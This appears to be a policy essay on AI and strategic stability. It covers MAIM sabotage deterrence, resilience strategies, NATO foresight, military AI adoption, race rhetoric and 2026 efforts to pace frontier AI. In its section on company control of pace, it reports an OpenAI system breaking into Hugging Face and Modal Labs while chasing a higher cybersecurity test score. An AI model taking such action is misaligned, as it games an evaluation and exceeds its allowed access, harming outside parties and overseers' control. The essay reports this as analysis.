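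States could verify limits on hardware more easily than limits on software. Geist and Lohn suggest an agreement not to station the weapons needed for a disarming strike within a certain distance of mobile launchers. They also think states could monitor the sensors that such a strike would need. This agreement would give leaders more time to decide, whatever software they use.

### Deterrence by sabotage

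Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because it would either save or destroy humanity, and most AI researchers at the time didn't think it was close. Seven years later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) focused on it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could quickly invent weapons that made its rivals' forces useless. It might locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or build a missile defence that worked. Its rivals couldn't trust it to hold back, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and hidden sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally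 bomb the data centres. Since each state would know that its own project was exposed to the same treatment, none would make an all-out bid for dominance.

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM threatens to act first, against a country that may not have attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. When China was about to test its first bomb in 1964, American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites and decided against it. Attacking China's data centres today would be far riskier.

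Critics have several objections, and some of the replies are better than others.

**Visibility.** A state has to recognise a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing power than they expected. A state could also mistakenly attack a rival that was only building an ordinary cloud-computing service. Spying adds a further risk, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

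Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals include inspections to improve visibility. That is a fair point about the race, but a policy that treats sabotage as legitimate makes it easier to order a mistaken attack, and the inspections don't exist yet.

MAIM needs some agreement about what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the red line, meaning AI systems carrying out AI research entirely on their own. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that such recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They add that vague red lines can work, since no enemy has shut down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which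 cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

The comparison with the grid is weak because everyone notices a blackout, whereas automation of research can increase gradually and out of sight. If the share of Google DeepMind's code changes that need human help fell from 88% to 50%, then 20%, then 5%, a rival would have no obvious moment to act, even with perfect information.

**Dispersal.** Arnold also expects the work to be spread across many laboratories and sites, too many for rivals to spy on or sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. This is convincing for training a new model but much less so afterwards, because a developer can copy the finished model to other sites. Pimpale adds that sabotage would have to come early; otherwise, a country with a large enough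 lead would already have trained the systems it needed.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would deter anyone. They argue that a state that gives in loses its AI programme, which is also the worst that can happen if it ignores the threat. If sabotage has a 70% chance of success, a state that carries on still has a 30% chance of keeping its programme. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger action. That reply works only if the stronger action is worse than losing the programme. It would then have to be something close to war, which MAIM is supposed to prevent.

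The premise that one country could gain a decisive lead is also open to doubt. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics, note that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated research could turn a short lead into a long one. Evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is mixed, so neither side can prove its case yet. Even a narrow lead could be dangerous if governments believed it would become permanent, as the UK's Take-Off scenario shows.

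### Making an AI lead matter less

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), RAND testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes a broader set of five dangers: a sudden decisive weapon, a gradual shift in the balance of power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability while AGI is being developed. MAIM mainly addresses the sudden weapon and AI that escapes control. It does little about a gradual shift in power, because there is no single project to sabotage. It might also add to the instability, since a country could start a war over a weapon that would never have worked.

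In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea of resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce. They draw on the Cold War, when both superpowers became safer once their forces could survive an attack. A country that can withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to start a war to prevent it.

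The two strategies give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, because the threat of sabotage restrains everyone. Frelinger and Mueller want the projects to be able to survive sabotage, so that nobody gains much by trying it. Which is safer depends largely on whether superintelligence would give its owner total military dominance. If it would, a well-protected project might provoke the attack it was built to withstand. If the advantage would be smaller or slower to arrive, as it has been with most military technologies, resilience carries much less risk than a standing threat to bomb a nuclear power's computers.

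Resilient nuclear forces are also useful under either assumption. Submarines that are hard to find, command centres that can survive a first strike and warning systems with independent sensors all give a leader reasons to wait before launching. They would help against an enemy with superintelligence or one with ordinary missiles, and during a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds.

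## Does technology drive security, or do governments and armed forces decide?

Strategists who argue over sabotage and resilience mostly take the race to build powerful AI as given. Critics of defence foresight call this technological determinism. It treats technology as developing by its own logic and then reshaping politics, although governments, companies and armed forces chose to fund, buy and use it.

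Whether planners treat technology as a driver of security affects what ministers think they can decide. If planners list faster targeting as a driver, a ministry will prepare for it, but may overlook that its own purchases help to speed up targeting, or that it could negotiate limits with a rival.

### The charge against NATO's planners

*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, accuses the NATO Science and Technology Organization of portraying innovation as an outside force that shapes geopolitics. It argues that technology, culture and institutions shape each other. The article quotes the organization's statement that critical technologies "will shape the future of geopolitical competition", but omits the rest of the sentence, which adds that "geopolitical competition will fuel future S&T development". The full sentence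 describes influence in both directions, which is close to what the article asks for.

The same NATO study contains better evidence for the charge. Its foreword describes geopolitics as "even driven by" science and technology, and a later passage claims that technology has always been central to who wins. NATO's science and technology strategy, which defence ministers endorsed in June 2025, similarly calls the field "a major driver of decisive advantage" (NATO, 2025). However, the study discusses choices for leaders under each of its six trends, which would be pointless if technology determined every outcome.

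NATO's scientists could also reply that their job is narrower than critics suppose. Expectations of a new technology often start too high, collapse and then recover, according to Wilton Park, and the scientist's task is to estimate when each capability will mature. A scientist can estimate that a quantum sensor will work by 2035 without claiming that anyone must buy it. But the estimate depends on how much governments spend on quantum sensors in the meantime.

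Jordán, in *Deconstructing the causal layers within NATO’s Strategic Foresight Analyses (2013–2023)*, looked for hidden assumptions in the alliance's other series of studies and sorted passages from the 2013, 2017 and 2023 editions under 84 codes, ten of which stood for worldviews. The 2023 edition had 52% of the passages that treated technology as a structural force and 57% of those expressing "Techno-Securitism", the belief that a state's security depends on staying technologically ahead of its rivals. An even split among the three editions would be 33%. This is weak evidence of a trend, because one person did the coding, an edition may score higher simply because it is longer, and Techno-Securitism became less prominent in 2017 before it returned.

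The structure of the 2023 edition supports the charge better than its wording does. Planners at NATO Allied Command Transformation combined two variables, disruption and cooperation, into four possible worlds. Technology, climate breakdown and scarce resources cause the disruption, and governments and other actors then "respond to these changes". The planners can fairly say that political choices mattered a great deal, since cooperation was one of the two variables, but they discarded the world with low disruption and high cooperation as improbable. Disruption increases in both pathways they went on to describe. The cooperative pathway includes arms control for new technologies, but only as a way of living with disruption, and governments don't slow the technology down in either pathway.

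*Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians, like planners, can slip into deterministic explanations without stating them.

### Why some armed forces adopt a technology and others don't

The main rival account starts from the fact that armed forces with the same technology often get very different results. In the mid-19th century, railways, rifles and the telegraph reached every European country at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first valued it mainly for planes that could spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned carriers into floating airfields.

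In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz explains such differences with his adoption-capacity theory. To copy a new way of fighting, an armed force must be able to afford to buy or build the technology and to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Cost is a bigger barrier when the technology is expensive per unit and has no civilian market. Organisational change is hardest when it threatens what an armed force sees as its main job, or the status of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

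Rich armed forces tend to extend their lead when a technology is expensive but fits existing habits. They may lose that lead to forces with less to give up if the technology is cheap but disruptive.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Project Maven, then a new programme for labelling drone video, looked easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously, was much more disruptive, and the US military had declined to fund it. Eight years later, Maven is widely used. After the X-47B, the Navy ordered a drone that supports pilots by refuelling their fighters instead of replacing them.

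That result supports the theory, though only Maven counts as a prediction, since the X-47B had already lost out by 2018. A simpler explanation for Maven's growth is that the Pentagon spent heavily on it and used it in a war. The theory also risks circular reasoning, because it is easy to call a technology "disruptive" after an armed force has rejected it. Horowitz acknowledges a similar risk in arguments about military culture, because it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it tries.

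In 2018, Horowitz left open how fast military AI would spread. Rivals would catch up quickly if it came mostly from commercial software, but the leaders would keep their advantage for longer if it needed enormous computing power or specialised military research. Both conditions now hold to some extent. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but a finished model is software that others can run far more cheaply. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects being first to bring only a limited advantage in most applications, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

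### Inventing AI and spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from a general-purpose technology by spreading it throughout its economy than by inventing it first, and that spreading it takes many ordinary engineers. Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply this reasoning to armed forces in *Engines of Power*, using electricity as their main example. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904, when its operators jammed Japanese naval radio, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit the lead fully.

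Suppose one army has AI that saves 30% of a headquarters' staff time but uses it in only one headquarters out of five. Its rival has an older system that saves 20% and uses it in three out of five. Across all headquarters, the army with the better AI saves 6% of staff time, while its rival saves 12%.

On this view, NATO's scientists pay too much attention to invention when they compare the United States and China. They report that 60% of the top AI institutions are American, and that from 2019 to 2023 China overtook the United States in highly cited papers in five research areas that Americans used to lead. Their forecast that China would award almost twice as many doctorates in science and engineering as the United States from 2025 is somewhat more relevant, but a count of working engineers would be more useful.

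The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service is a reasonable test of Ding's argument. Through it, the Pentagon spread language models that others invented to most of its staff within ten months. If diffusion is what counts, this should eventually matter more than a slightly better model in a rival's laboratory. So far, the known uses are mostly paperwork. Ding and Dafoe expect the military effects of a general technology to be broad but delayed, so a slow start fits their theory, but the expected delay also makes the theory hard to refute by 2030.

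How widely AI spreads matters less when one copy of the best system is enough. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened network that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never defeated. An attacker targeting that network needs only one copy of Astra, and giving Sol to many more people wouldn't help.

Competition between states may explain why governments feel compelled to adopt new technology. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt it to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. Adoption is then a political decision, but each government makes it under pressure that it can't remove alone. A planner who treats AI as an outside force may therefore be roughly right about what one ministry can do but underestimate what several governments could do together.

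### The air power comparison

A forecast can allow for how armed forces organise and what countermeasures their opponents take. In *Global Trends 2030*, the National Intelligence Council cautioned that cyber power might fall short of its enthusiasts' claims, as air power had. Between the world wars, the Italian general Giulio Douhet and others expected bombers to win wars quickly by terrorising cities. In 1940, Britain met German bombers with radar, fighters and a command system that directed the fighters to their targets, and its civilians did not force the government to surrender.

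The comparison between cyber power and air power has held up fairly well. NATO's scientists note that Russia launched a cyberattack just before its 2022 invasion to disrupt Ukraine's military command, but Ukraine's forces kept fighting. Air power's enthusiasts were also wrong about the bombers of 1940, which failed to break Britain. But nuclear weapons made their claims much more plausible five years later, when two American bombers devastated Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI agents that can break into a hardened network for a few hundred dollars might make similar claims about cyber power more plausible, unless defenders use AI to catch up.

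### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

Official documents often describe AI development as a race. China's 2017 national plan called AI a "major strategic opportunity" and aimed to build a first-mover advantage. That September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". NATO's scientists want like-minded nations to "win this race". The goal of the Pentagon's 2026 strategy is "military AI dominance".

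Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is risky even if nobody is racing yet. It could crowd out discussion of how to use AI well, and could start a real race in which developers cut corners on safety. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre objected that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense, but he shared the worry about safety.

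Hostile speeches can lead two governments into a race that neither wanted. Suppose each values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both sides at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Restraint is then the better choice for each if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Hostile speeches can lower that estimate below two-thirds, so that both sides choose to race.

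If the government assigns a value of 5 to racing alone, however, racing is better whatever the rival does, and reassurance will not help. Talk of a race can also have this effect by exaggerating the prize, as Putin's remark did.

For example, in the 1960 US election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach America. Kennedy's officials soon learned that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. Talk of a gap was probably only one cause of the deployment, because the US Air Force wanted the missiles anyway.

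The evidence for AI is thinner. China published its AI plan nine months after the Obama White House published one, and American officials and executives then cited China's plan as a reason to do more. Each side's strategy may have encouraged the other's, or both governments may have noticed the same advances in machine learning at about the same time. Talk of a race has probably added to the competition, but nobody has shown how much.

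### Government control of access in 2026

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these arrangements as a licensing system in practice.

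The government showed that it has some power over technology when it took a company's best models off the market for 19 days. It controlled who could use finished models, but not how fast the company develops new ones. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell what would lead to another withdrawal.

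China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still reach Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, which is realistic because no government can recall a model that people around the world have downloaded.

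The Chinese draft could slow the spread of some techniques, but it does not slow AI development inside China. If Ding is right, it may not hold back foreign rivals much either, provided they have enough engineers of their own.

### Company control of pace

AI companies still largely set the pace of development. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system broke into the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

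More than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that circulated among staff at the leading AI companies. According to The AI Daily Brief, they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development deliberately. The signatories help to set that pace, but each can slow only one company and has reason to fear that the others will carry on.

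On 30 November, Anthropic tried to slow its AI development alone. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

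WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

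That is about 6% of the six weeks. A small gain is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, so the company may make up lost time. But Anthropic is using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to protect its models better against theft. Those improvements could be worth more than a few days' delay.

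Commercial pressure may also be weaker than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't panic, but one day's trading is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements to limit intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said the leading companies would have to join and credibly show that they had slowed down. Both the United States and China would also have to take part, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

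Some observers doubt Anthropic's motives. The Fudan analysis describes the proposal as part of a safety narrative that strengthens the company's market position. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed. The November delay counts somewhat against this view, but Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so the race argument limits even a company that wants to slow down.

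American companies could slow down for longer if they did it together. Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A six-week halt by all of them would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that size. The US government might need a new law to order such a halt, because export controls govern who receives a technology, not how fast a company develops it at home. It would also need a way to check that nobody was secretly training a model.

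A one-year halt could erase the United States' entire lead, so Washington would be unlikely to accept one unless China stopped too. A joint halt would resemble the low-disruption, high-cooperation scenario that NATO's planners discarded in 2023. They may have been right that it is improbable, but ministers who want to know what such an agreement would require will need a scenario that includes it.
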